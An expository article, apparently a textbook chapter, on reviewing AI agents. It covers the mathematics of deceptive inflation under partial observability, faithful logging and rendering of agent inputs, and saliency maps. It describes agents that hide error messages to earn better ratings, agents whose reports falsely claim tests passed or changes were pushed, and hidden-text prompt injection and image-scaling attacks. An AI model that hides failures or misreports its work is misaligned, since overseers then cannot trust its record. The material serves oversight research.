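In the paper's worked example, an agent installs drivers for an Nvidia graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, software that needs those drivers. The reviewer sees a log of messages but not the agent's commands. The agent can add `2> /dev/null` to a command to discard error messages while keeping success messages.

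Installing only the drivers scores 1 point, and also installing CUDA successfully brings the total to 11. If the CUDA installation fails, the score is −4 when the log shows the failure and −5 when the agent hides it, assuming the reviewer subtracts one point for concealment. A log that mentions only the drivers could mean that the agent stopped there or that it hid a failure. If the reviewer assigns probability $h$ to a hidden failure, the expected score is $(1-h) - 5h = 1 - 6h$.

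The table shows average values in two of the settings that Lang and colleagues tested.

| After installing the drivers, the agent... | True value (50% chance of success) | Rated value ($h = 0.5$) | True value (10% chance of success) | Rated value ($h = 0.9$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

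In the first setting, the agent should try the installation and log any errors. But hiding them gets a better rating, because the reviewer values a silent log at −2 and a visible failure at −4. The reviewer overestimates the hiding policy by 1.5 points on average, so this is deceptive inflation. The honest policy would be rated best only if the reviewer put the chance of concealment above five in six.

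A suspicious reviewer causes a different problem in the second setting. Installing CUDA will probably fail, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But a reviewer who is 90% sure that silence means the agent is hiding something rates stopping the lowest of the three options. Training therefore favours trying to install CUDA with any errors visible, even though the attempt will probably fail. This is overjustification, and it lowers the true value by 3.5 points.

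In a second example, the agent installs Python and can then add NumPy, a library whose installer prints nothing when it succeeds. The agent can also request a detailed log, which the reviewer finds annoying. Suppose the NumPy installation has a 50% chance of success and the detailed log carries a one-point penalty. If the reviewer thinks there is less than a 30% chance that silence means success, training favours the detailed log. Above 30%, it favours skipping NumPy, because the reviewer gives the agent credit for the silence. Installing NumPy without the detailed log is actually the best option, but it never gets the highest rating, however likely the reviewer thinks it is that silence means success.

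### When ratings determine what the reviewer wants

Part of the trouble is that ordinary RLHF ignores the reviewer's limited view. Lang and colleagues therefore ask how much developers could learn from the same choices if they knew the reviewer's belief $B$ exactly. If the reviewer sees everything, Boltzmann-rational choices determine the value of every run up to an added constant, which makes no difference to which policy is best. If the view is partial, a value function $\tilde{G}$ fits all the choices exactly when

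$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker B \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma.$$

Here $\ker B$ is the set of all changes to the values of runs that average to zero under the reviewer's belief, whatever the reviewer sees. The set $\operatorname{im} \Gamma$ contains the values that some assignment of rewards to states could produce. Their overlap is the *ambiguity*. If it contains only zero, the ratings determine the true values up to a constant. Otherwise, even unlimited ratings cannot distinguish the true values from some false ones.

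The CUDA example has such an ambiguity. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so the ratings depend only on the average value of the two cases. If the reviewer thinks the cases are equally likely, we could add 100 points to success with errors hidden and subtract 100 from success with errors logged without changing any rating, yet an agent trained on those values would hide its errors.

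The NumPy example has no ambiguity. The developers know from ratings of the other logs that stopping after Python is worth 1. If the reviewer values the silent log at 1.5 and thinks there is a 10% chance that it means success, the value $x$ of a quiet installation must satisfy $1.5 = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1x$, so $x = 6$. The developers can therefore undo the effect of the reviewer's partial view.

In simulations of four settings, two for each example, ordinary RLHF settled on a suboptimal policy every time. Training that took the reviewer's view into account found the best policy in three. In the first CUDA setting, the agent it produced still hid errors, and the researchers attributed its success in the second to luck, since the ambiguity was present there too. They also constructed a case in which some of the value functions that fit the ratings lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF does.

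### How far real reviewers fit the model

These corrections depend on a known model of the reviewers' beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that when this model leaves no ambiguity, small enough errors in it cause only small errors in the inferred values. The guarantee weakens as the model gets closer to leaving an ambiguity. It also assumes that reviewers assign probabilities to whole histories of states, which the researchers accept is unrealistic in a complex environment.

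Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that reviewers judge a few features of a run, such as whether some code is simple or has a security vulnerability. In one example, a reviewer reads four blocks of code and misses the vulnerability in one of them. The ratings then don't depend on how the reviewer feels about vulnerabilities, so a reward function that rewards vulnerabilities fits the ratings as well as the true one. Adding a block whose vulnerability the reviewer notices solves this problem. To the reviewer, the new block differs from the misread one only in having a vulnerability, so the difference between their ratings gives the value of a vulnerability. The method works only if the developers know what the reviewer noticed in each block.

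Developers will rarely know that much. Lang and Forré prove that a substitute belief model will work if it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model can, and leaves no ambiguity itself. They suggest building one from a large pretrained model, but their paper is theoretical and they do not test this.

Reviewers' ratings may also reflect things the model leaves out. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which people's beliefs about an agent's capabilities affected which behaviour they preferred. A rater who overestimates an agent's capabilities might prefer a short but risky route, and so teach the agent to take a route it cannot handle. Knowing exactly what the rater thought happened in the run would not reveal the overestimate.

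Lang and colleagues say that real people don't follow the Boltzmann rule, but that the rule is probably optimistic, so problems in practice should be at least as bad as those in the model. That seems right for systematic errors, such as a consistent preference for tidy logs. Unlike random errors, these would not average out over many comparisons, and training could exploit them.

The model also assumes that the reviewer's belief stays fixed while the agent changes. A reviewer who discovered the trick with error messages would become more suspicious of silent logs. The paper shows that $J_{\text{obs}}$ equals $J$, and the problem disappears, when the reviewer knows the agent's policy exactly and reasons perfectly. Real reviewers fall somewhere between these extremes, and the second CUDA setting shows that suspicion alone does not solve the problem.

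The simulations used an artificial reviewer that followed the assumed rule exactly, so they confirm the mathematics but provide little evidence about how people review. The robot hand is better evidence that such failures occur in practice. Lang and Forré also cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which language models misled people with little time or expertise into overrating the models' answers and programs.

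### What the agent's observations would repair

In the CUDA example, reviewers could avoid the problem by reading the agent's commands and the output it received. A real agent that discards error messages doesn't receive them either, but the record would show the command that discarded them and no success message after it, so reviewers could infer that the installation had failed. They would no longer mistake a hidden failure for stopping early, and the hiding policy would get its true value of 3 in the first setting, below the 3.5 for logging errors. Reviewers could also tell the two kinds of successful installation apart, which would remove the ambiguity.

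Li and colleagues tested a version of this remedy with an automated reviewer. A language model monitor reads the agent's full trajectory and writes a critique of any deception it finds. A separate verifier checks the critique against the trajectory, and the agent loses reward if the verifier upholds the critique. They prove that the agent does not deceive in equilibrium if three conditions hold: the verifier is perfect, at least one truly optimal policy involves no deception, and the penalty exceeds what the agent can gain by deceiving an evaluator with a limited view. An imperfect verifier can also be enough, under a similar condition on the penalty, if its average scores are off by less than half the reward for a correct critique. Errors that small cannot make a wrong critique score higher than a right one.

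In experiments with small open-weight models, the method beat the strongest alternatives by 26.0% at reducing deception in role-playing tasks, by 15.3% at completing search tasks without deception, and by 39.8% in simulated online shopping. These results support giving the reviewer the whole trajectory, although the training and the verifier may account for part of the gain. A human reviewer would have to read the same material without getting tired. Training an agent against any such display also creates risks.

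A reviewer who receives the same input as the agent can still know less than the agent if they can't interpret it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that streams its camera and LiDAR data (laser distance measurements) to a person. The person can't interpret the LiDAR points, so the drone may have a much better idea of the shape and distance of nearby objects.

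The person could ask the agent what the data show, but training an agent to answer honestly is difficult. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. The agent may instead learn to give the answers that evaluators would judge true. These can match honest answers during training but could differ later, for instance if a wind gauge jams at "no wind" and the evaluators trust it while the agent has reason not to. The theorem does not establish how often training would produce an honest agent anyway.

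Showing raters the agent's input also doesn't reveal facts that the agent never received. If the listing in the deleted-folder case gave no sign that the folder was in use, a rater who read it wouldn't know about the colleague's crashed program and might still reward the deletion. To correct the rating, someone has to examine the system's state directly, for example by checking which files were open at the time.

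### When the agent affects what people see

Lang and colleagues assume that the reviewer's view depends only on the state, and leave aside agents that directly influence what people are shown. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study an assistant that can have this influence in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. They call an action *observation-interfering* if another action would have the same effect on the state and the immediate reward but give the person a more informative signal. Signal A is more informative than signal B if a person could reproduce B from A without knowing the state, but could not reproduce A from B in the same way.

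The assistant in their model shares the person's goals, though it has to learn what they are. In one example, it tries to install CUDA on a machine where logging is off, with a 50% chance of success. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which gains 1 point if CUDA is installed and loses 2 if it is not. Without a log, the experiment would lose half a point on average, so the person is better off skipping it. If the assistant turns logging on, the person runs the experiment only when the installation has succeeded, and gains half a point on average. An assistant that benefits from the real outcome has a reason to reveal its errors, so it does, whereas one trained on ratings may hide them.

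Even a perfectly aligned assistant sometimes has to remove information. Suppose a person asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which ones work with the other software. If it cannot send a message, its best option is to delete the incompatible versions from the list. Emmons and colleagues prove that at least one optimal solution avoids removing information if the assistant has no private information or can communicate freely with the person. They also show that a person who knows the assistant's rule for deleting versions learns more from the short list than from the full one.

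The assistant may also interfere to learn what the person prefers, or to make a decision easier. To illustrate the second reason, suppose one of two settings is better by either 1 point or 7, and the assistant can show a manual with the exact values or a summary that says only which is better. For a Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta = 1$, the summary yields about 3.93 points on average and the manual about 3.86. The difference is tiny and depends on assuming that people make more mistakes when less is at stake.

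An agent may leave a gap in the record for innocent reasons, so a gap is weak evidence of a bad aim unless the reviewer knows why the agent left it. But those innocent reasons assume that the agent shares the person's goals, which is often what the reviewer is trying to establish. Reviewers are safer with a record kept by software that the agent cannot alter. Even then, the agent can keep evidence out of the record, for example by discarding an error message before the software can log it.

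## Recording and displaying the input the agent received

The software that delivers an agent's input can also save a copy for reviewers. The input usually goes through several conversions before it reaches the agent, so a copy saved too early may contain colours, text or images that the agent never received.

### Four steps from input to display

1. *Capture* the input at the last point before the policy. For a game-playing agent, this is the array of numbers that enters the neural network. For a language model, it is the full content of each call, including the instructions, any images and whatever remains of earlier steps.
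2. *Store* the input with the action that followed it, under the same step number. The entry should also give the versions of the policy and the conversion software, and the contents of any internal memory that the policy carries from one step to the next.
3. *Render* the stored input for people, without fetching anything from the environment again. A web page that an agent visited last week may have changed since.
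4. *Check* the rendering against the stored input.

An error of one step in pairing inputs with actions can reverse a reviewer's verdict. If the studio's agent deleted the folder and then received a warning, a log that is off by one step would show the warning arriving before the deletion.

Developers can test the stored copy of the input by feeding it back to the policy. If they fix any randomness and restore the policy's internal memory, it should choose the same action again. If it doesn't, the record is probably missing something. Hosted language models sometimes give different outputs for identical inputs, so for them a mismatch is weaker evidence that the record is incomplete.

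A rendering can go wrong by hiding information or by adding it. Write $R(o)$ for the rendering of an observation $o$, and leave earlier steps aside for simplicity. The rendering hides something that matters if two observations produce the same display but affect the agent differently:

$$R(o) = R(o') \quad\text{although}\quad \pi(a \mid o) \neq \pi(a \mid o') \text{ for some action } a.$$

A display adds information if it depends on a part of the state that the agent did not receive. To test for this, developers can change something outside the agent's view and confirm that the display stays the same. To test for information that the display hides, they can change one pixel or one line of text in the stored input and confirm that the display changes too. Both tests compare files rather than people's impressions, so a display could pass the second test by making one pixel slightly darker,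 even though no reviewer would notice it.

### What a game-playing agent receives

Atari 2600 games are a common test for reinforcement learning, and agents that play them often receive much less than a person would see on the screen. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) list the conversions they used, which shrink a colour frame in the following order.

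| Stage | Dimensions | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Colour frame from the game | 210 × 160 × 3 | 100,800 |
| After conversion to grey | 210 × 160 | 33,600 |
| After halving each side | 105 × 80 | 8,400 |
| After cropping to the playing area | 80 × 80 | 6,400 |

The agent receives about 6% as many values as the original frame contains. The software also rescales each value to between 0 and 1. This loses no information, but a display has to reverse the rescaling.

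Each of the other conversions can remove something a reviewer would take for granted. One common formula for greyscaling gives a pixel the value $0.299r + 0.587g + 0.114b$, where $r$, $g$ and $b$ are its amounts of red, green and blue. A pure red of 255 and a pure green of 130 both become 76. If a game marked enemies in that red and allies in that green, a reviewer watching in colour might think the agent had knowingly attacked an ally. Shrinking the frame can blur a shot one pixel wide into the background. Cropping can remove the score or the number of lives left. Some developers also *mask* part of the picture, filling it with a single colour so the agent can't use it.

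A single frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving, so many Atari agents receive a stack of recent frames, commonly four, as one input. If a display shows only the newest frame, the reviewer can't see the motion. Playing the four frames as a short loop would show it. Many agents also skip frames and act only on every fourth one, so the game they receive is choppier than a video of every frame.

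Greydanus and colleagues trained agents that received one frame at a time and had an internal memory of 256 units. That memory could hold information about the ball's speed, which a picture of the current frame would not show.

Other agents have a *limited field of view*. In many maze games, the agent receives only the squares near it or in front of it, but the usual video shows the entire maze from above. Shading the squares outside the agent's view shows reviewers what the agent couldn't see, but reviewers can still see those squares themselves. Blacking them out removes the extra information but makes it harder to follow where the agent is going.

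The usual video differs from the agent's input because it is made for people. In the widely used Gym format for environments, one function returns the observation and a separate function draws the picture. Developers normally place their conversions between the environment and the policy, so the picture doesn't go through them. Even research on what agents attend to may use the human version. Greydanus and colleagues, for example, enlarged their saliency maps and laid them over the full-size colour frames. This makes objects easier to recognise, but a viewer could easily conclude that the agent had seen the colours.

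### Tools that show the input beside a picture

Deshpande, Eysenbach and Schneider (2020), in *Interactive Visualization for Debugging RL*, point out that researchers debug agents using representations that differ from the ones the agents receive. Their tool, Vizarel, shows both. For example, an agent that balances a pendulum receives only the sine and cosine of the pendulum's angle $\theta$ and the speed $\dot{\theta}$ at which the angle changes. Vizarel plots each of these three numbers over a run. When the user points to a step on the plot, it displays a picture of the pendulum at that moment.

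The numbers and the picture each make up for a weakness in the other. Few people can imagine a pendulum's position from a sine and a cosine, and a robot arm is even harder to imagine from a long list of joint readings. But a still picture of the pendulum doesn't show how fast it is swinging, while the agent receives the exact speed. A reviewer with only the picture might think the agent had pushed the wrong way when it was actually slowing a fast swing.

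Vizarel also helps users find steps worth examining. It arranges an agent's stored experiences on a two-dimensional map and enlarges the points where the agent's estimate of future reward was furthest off. Selecting a point brings up the run it came from. Deshpande and colleagues designed the tool for researchers training agents. They demonstrate it with a worked example but don't compare people who had it with people who didn't.

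### Screenshots, accessibility trees and hidden text

Many browser agents read a page's accessibility tree, which browsers build mainly for screen readers (programs that read pages aloud to people who can't see them). The tree takes its text from the page's code rather than its appearance, so it can contain more than a screenshot in some parts of the page and less in others.

The accessibility tree can include text below the visible part of the page, labels written only for screen readers, and words in the same colour as the background. It can also omit elements the page's author marked as decorative. Suppose a booking site has a button that reads "Continue" on the screen but "Continue and add insurance" in the tree. If an agent that reads the tree presses the button, the click would look harmless in a screenshot, but a reviewer reading the tree would see that the agent was buying insurance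 nobody had asked for.

Text that people can't see matters most when somebody has put it there to influence the agent. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) lists hidden text among the ways a page can carry instructions meant to hijack an agent. If the agent followed such instructions, a reviewer with only the screenshot would see it abandon its task for no visible reason, and might blame the agent's aims for behavior that an outsider's text had caused.

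Screenshots can also leave out things that a person at the computer would see. According to Anthropic, the operating system draws some drop-down menus outside the area that a browser screenshot captures. Somebody watching the monitor would see an open menu that the agent seemed unable to use, but the menu would be missing from the agent's input. Anthropic advises developers to log the full transcript and draw the agent's clicks on the screenshots.

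Drawing clicks on the recorded image helps reviewers tell whether the agent chose the wrong action or misplaced its click. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, describe an agent that understands the user wants to keep a file but clicks Delete instead of Save because it misjudges where the button is. An action log would record only a click on Delete. The click's position on the image, together with the agent's written reasoning, could show that it was aiming for Save. Jones and colleagues call such reasoning an imperfect proxy for what the agent was trying to do, since it may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

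### Changes after the developer's copy

A company that builds an agent on another company's model usually can't record the exact input the model receives. It can save what it sends, but the provider's software may alter this before it reaches the model.

Image resizing is a common example. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* explains that Claude models divide an image into patches of 28 × 28 pixels. On the standard tier, an image of width $w$ and height $h$ must satisfy

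$$\left\lceil \frac{w}{28} \right\rceil \left\lceil \frac{h}{28} \right\rceil \leq 1568,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up, and neither side may exceed 1,568 pixels. A screenshot of 1920 × 1080 pixels would need 69 × 39 = 2,691 patches, so the software reduces it to 1456 × 819, which needs 1,560. The model then receives about 58% of the original number of pixels. Greater reductions can make small details very hard to see: a checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 3840 × 2160 screen is only about 5 pixels wide at 1280 × 720. A reviewer who opens the original file might wonder how the agent missed a box that is perfectly clear at full size.

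Shrinking an image can also change what it appears to show. The security firm Trail of Bits studied this problem in several AI products, including Google's Vertex AI Studio, which showed users the full-size image while the model received a smaller version. The firm's *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them. If software does transform an image, the firm advises developers always to show users the version the model receives, even in tools without a graphical interface.

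Developers can follow this advice by resizing the image themselves, then saving and displaying the resized file. Anthropic also offers a setting that makes its service reject an oversized image instead of shrinking it, so developers get an error rather than an unnoticed change. By default, the service rejects oversized screenshots returned through its computer-use and browser-use tools. Animations need a separate check because Anthropic notes that its models use only the first frame.

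Text can also lose content before it reaches the agent. Many coding agents cut off a command's output after a certain length. In the deleted-folder case, the listing might run to 3,000 lines, with the lock file on line 950, while the agent receives only the first 200. An investigator who reruns the command would find the lock file and conclude that the agent had ignored it. The log should therefore contain the shortened text, including any notice that the software cut it.

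During long runs, earlier input may have to be removed because a model can hold only a limited number of tokens, which are small units of text or image. Anthropic estimates that a screenshot takes up 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, so well under 100 of them can fill a 200,000-token limit. It suggests keeping the three newest screenshots and replacing older ones, in batches of 25, with the words "[Image omitted]". For longer tasks, it recommends replacing the history with a summary. A warning that the agent received at step 10 may therefore be missing from its input at step 60. Reviewers need to know both whether the agent received the information and whether it was still in the input when the agent acted.

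Sometimes the provider shortens the agent's input itself. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a feature in which Claude summarises older parts of a conversation on the company's servers. Its *Context editing* describes another, which replaces the oldest tool results with placeholder text before the model receives the prompt. Anthropic tells developers that they can keep the full history on their own side and need not match it to the edited version. This makes an agent easier to run but can mislead reviewers, because the developer's log may show a warning in full when the model received only a placeholder. When the service summarises a conversation, its response includes a notice, which developers can save with the step. Alternatively, they can shorten the conversation themselves, so that their copy matches what the model receives.

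### Why the agent's own report is not enough

Reviewers may rely on an agent's summary of its work because the inputs are long, but these summaries can omit most of the agent's actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such summaries with logs from a collection of 5,851 real coding sessions. In the 5,115 sessions where they could match a summary to a log, the average summary referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median summary made four claims. Some omission is inevitable, because a summary that covered every action would be as long as the log.

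To estimate how much a reader could work out, the researchers gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the kinds of action the agent had taken, using six categories such as reading, writing and running commands. Its lists had an average $F_1$ score of 0.202, which combines the share of listed actions that were correct with the share of real actions that were listed. A perfect list scores 1. The model recovered roughly a fifth of the log. People might do better or worse, and the score mostly reflects how short the reports were. For example, a list of four correct entries for a session with 59 actions would score only $2 \times 4/(4+59) \approx 0.13$.

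Short reports are a bigger problem because reviewers can't always trust what they do contain. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims by hand and found a supporting action in the log for only 36. They had picked the claims to cover a range of verdicts from an automated checker, so this is not an estimate for reports in general. One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had searched through the test files without running any tests. Another said it had pushed its changes to a shared repository, but the log contained no push command.

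The further the agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. Reports that left out more actions were also not a useful warning that the developer would later change or remove the agent's code. Reports from sessions where that happened omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than reports from other sessions.

These figures cover only actions. A report that accurately listed all 59 actions could still leave out the files and command output the agent had read. The reviewer would still be doing action-only review, using the agent's own account of its actions.

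### What the log of the Tempe crash revealed

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The next day, the city's police chief, Sylvia Moir, discussed the car's footage. She said the crash would have been difficult to avoid, whether a person or a computer was driving, because Herzberg "came from the shadows right into the roadway" (Fortune, 2018).

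The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later obtained a playback of the car's sensor data. Video from two forward-facing cameras, including one that the driving system used, did not show Herzberg until about two seconds before impact, but the car's radar had detected her at 5.6 seconds, from about 350 feet away. The log also recorded how the system classified her at that point.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
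|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane |

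Whenever the classification changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting its path. It kept treating Herzberg as something that had just appeared, so it never detected that a person was steadily crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. When it detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it waited another second before braking. Uber had added this delay to prevent hard braking after false alarms.

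The video suggested that the information had arrived too late, but the log showed that the software had received it in time and misinterpreted it. These explanations call for different fixes. Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and to allow for people crossing anywhere. In the company's simulation of the crash, software with these and other changes began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision.

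One of the misleading videos came from a camera that provided input to the driving system, so showing reviewers part of an agent's real input is not always enough. A faithful display would also have had to include the system's radar and lidar data. Even then, the raw sensor readings would not have shown that the software was discarding Herzberg's earlier positions. For an agent with several components, developers should also save what each component passes to the next.

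The sensor log explained only part of the crash. The car's human operator was supposed to take over in an emergency but spent most of the last six seconds looking down. To find out what the operator could have seen, police and NTSB investigators returned to the road at the same time of night. The scene was much brighter than in the video, and an officer driving the car could see a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet away.

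### Choosing a rendering

Developers can show reviewers the stored input in several forms. A *first-person* rendering shows only what the agent received, such as the 80 × 80 grey image or the resized screenshot. A *side-by-side* rendering adds an ordinary picture of the environment. A *text* rendering is a transcript of the messages, accessibility trees and tool output, or a list of sensor readings.

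| Rendering | Best suited to | Storage | Privacy | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person | Agents that receive images | Moderate to high | Images may show unrelated private material | Short per step if the image is clear |
| Side-by-side | Inputs that people find hard to interpret | Highest, with two versions of each step | Highest exposure, since the second picture may show more than the agent saw | Longer, because reviewers have to compare |
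| Text | Agents that read text or trees | Usually lowest | Easier to search and redact | Long for large trees and outputs |

A side-by-side display should make clear which picture the agent received. Otherwise reviewers may rely on the more attractive one and assume the agent saw everything in it.

Recording an agent's input often takes less storage than one might expect. At one byte per value, a million steps of the grey Atari input take 6.4 gigabytes before compression, compared with about 101 gigabytes for the colour frames. With language models, each call usually repeats the earlier conversation, so saving every call in full stores the same material many times. If each step adds one unit of material, saving every call over $n$ steps takes $n(n+1)/2$ units. For 60 steps that is 1,830 units, about 30 times as much as the conversation itself. Developers can avoid most of this by saving each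 message or image once and recording which ones each call contained and in what order.

An agent working in someone's email or files may receive passwords, medical details or messages from people who never agreed to a review. Removing this material protects people's privacy but makes the display less faithful to what the agent received. Each deletion should leave a visible mark so that reviewers know the agent received something there. If a deleted passage might explain the agent's action, a smaller group of reviewers could have access to the original.

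Reading time may be the tightest limit on review. The sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained 355,942 actions. Spending ten seconds on the input behind each one would take a reviewer about 990 hours. Only 1,148 of the actions matched a pattern for commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a folder and its contents. Checking the inputs behind those at the same rate would take a little over three hours. But the pattern would miss other kinds of harm, and the decisive information might have arrived many steps before the command. Reviewers who start from a risky action therefore need to be able to search everything that was still in the agent's input when it acted.

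## Marking which parts of the input the agent used

A faithful copy of the input shows what reached the agent, but much of that input may not have affected what the agent did. A *saliency map* is an overlay marking the parts of an input that most affect the agent's output, by some stated measure. Different measures can highlight different things in the same frame, and some produce maps that barely depend on what the agent has learned.

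Researchers often say that an agent "attends to" the parts of the input that its map highlights. They mean only that, by the chosen measure, those parts influence the output.

### Gradients

Let $f(x)$ be one of the network's outputs, such as its score for moving left, and let $x_i$ be one pixel of the input. The gradient saliency of that pixel is

$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

the rate at which the output changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter and everything else stays the same. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give the example $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where the gradient is simply the pair of weights $(w_1, w_2)$. Software can compute the gradient for every pixel in a single backward pass through the network, so these maps are cheap.

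Because a gradient describes only tiny changes, it can miss an input that has already had its full effect. Suppose the output is the smaller of $x$ and 1, and $x$ is 3. The gradient is zero, yet setting $x$ to zero would cut the output from 1 to 0. A method called *integrated gradients* deals with this by adding up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline input $\bar{x}$, such as a black image:

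$$(x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

With a baseline of zero, the gradient in the example is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 after that. The input therefore gets a score of $3 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 1$, which is the entire output.

Gradients can also point to changes that make no physical sense. Greydanus and colleagues note that changing an image in the direction of the gradient tends to produce something unlike any real image. They also found gradient maps of Atari agents hard to interpret.

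### Blurring part of the picture

Greydanus and colleagues instead remove information from a small area of the frame and run the policy again. For a chosen pixel $(i,j)$, they blend the current frame $I_t$ with a blurred copy of it, $B_t$, to get an altered frame $I'_t$:

$$I'_t = M_{ij} \odot B_t + (1 - M_{ij}) \odot I_t.$$

The mask $M_{ij}$ is a bell curve centred on the chosen pixel, with a standard deviation of five pixels, and $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. If the ball is at that spot, the blend smears it out, and the policy can no longer tell exactly where it is. The saliency of the spot is half the squared change in the policy's outputs:

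$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\|\pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t})\right\|^2.$$

Here $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames so far, $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with only the newest frame blurred, and $\pi_u$ gives the policy's raw outputs, one number per action. The softmax function then turns those numbers into probabilities. The example below uses invented numbers for an agent with three possible actions.

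| Area blurred | Output for left | Output for right | Output for stay | Saliency | Probability of left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 | | 79% |
| Around the ball | 1.2 | 0.9 | −1.0 | 0.40 | 54% |
| An empty corner | 1.9 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.005 | 77% |
| Around the displayed score | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.50 | 79% |

For the ball, the calculation is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.8^2 + 0.4^2) = 0.40$. The displayed score gets the highest saliency, even though blurring it doesn't change the probability that the agent moves left. Blurring the score raises all three outputs by 1, and softmax depends only on the differences between them. Such a map could easily mislead a reviewer who wants to know why the agent moved left.

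Greydanus and colleagues calculated the score at every fifth pixel in each direction, so an 80 × 80 frame took 256 reruns instead of 6,400. They made a second map the same way for the agent's estimate of its future reward.

To check the method, they trained some agents on frames where a few "hint pixels" at the top encoded the move that an expert agent would probably make. Control agents received random values in those pixels. All the agents played at least as well as the human baseline, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play. But the saliency maps differed clearly, and the hint pixels stood out for the agents that had learned to rely on them. This is good evidence for the method because the researchers knew in advance what the maps should show. It was also an easy case, because the hint was one strong cue in a part of the frame that held nothing else.

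Their interpretations of ordinary games are less well supported. In Pong, the agent often won with a shot that its opponent couldn't return. From the video alone, the researchers thought it was luring the opponent down and then aiming high. The map showed that little besides the agent's own paddle mattered as the ball approached, so they concluded that the agent had learned a fixed routine that worked against this predictable opponent. But the method blurs only the newest frame, and this agent had a memory, so it could have been using the ball's position in earlier frames. Playing the agent against a different opponent would have been a more direct test.

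### Passing relevance backwards

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* starts from the output and divides it among the units of the layer before, in proportion to what each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the input:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}}\,R_j.$$

$R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$ in the later layer, and $q_{ij}$ measures what unit $i$ contributed to it. If a unit with a relevance of 10 received contributions of 3 and 1, it passes back 7.5 and 2.5. This avoids hundreds of reruns, but the result depends on how $q_{ij}$ is defined. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) used a rule for Atari agents that counts only positive contributions. This gives sharp maps but could hide an object whose main effect was to lower the values of the units it fed into.

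### Pictures in which the agent would act differently

A saliency map marks the important parts of a frame but doesn't show what change to them would alter the agent's action. A *counterfactual state* is an altered version of the input in which the agent would have acted differently. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an agent playing Space Invaders moves left and shoots, but moves right if one enemy is removed from the frame.

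Changing pixels directly to find such a picture tends to produce visual noise, so Olson and colleagues use a generative model, a network that creates new images. They first divide the agent's network in two. One part, $A$, turns the frame $s$ into a list of 256 numbers, and the final layer, $\pi$, turns that list into a probability for each action.

1. An *encoder* compresses the frame into 16 numbers. A second network tries to predict the agent's action probabilities from them, and training penalises the encoder when this works. The 16 numbers end up describing the scene without the details that determined the action.
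2. A *generator* learns to redraw the frame from those 16 numbers and the action probabilities. It has to use the probabilities to fill in what the encoder left out.
3. To get a different action $a'$, the software looks for the nearest internal state $z^*$ in which the agent would choose it:

$$\min_{z^*} \left\|E_w(A(s)) - z^*\right\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \arg\max_a \pi(D_w(z^*),a) = a'.$$

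4. The generator redraws the scene with the new action probabilities, and the software highlights whatever changed.

In the third step, $E_w$ and $D_w$ convert the agent's internal state to and from a more compact form. Searching in that form keeps the result close to states the agent enters. The software replaces the strict condition with a term that favours $a'$.

The condition in that step applies to an internal state rather than to the finished picture, so the method doesn't guarantee that the agent would choose $a'$ if it received the picture. Developers could check by giving the agent the picture, but they would have to convert it first, because this agent receives four small grey frames and the generator draws a single colour one.

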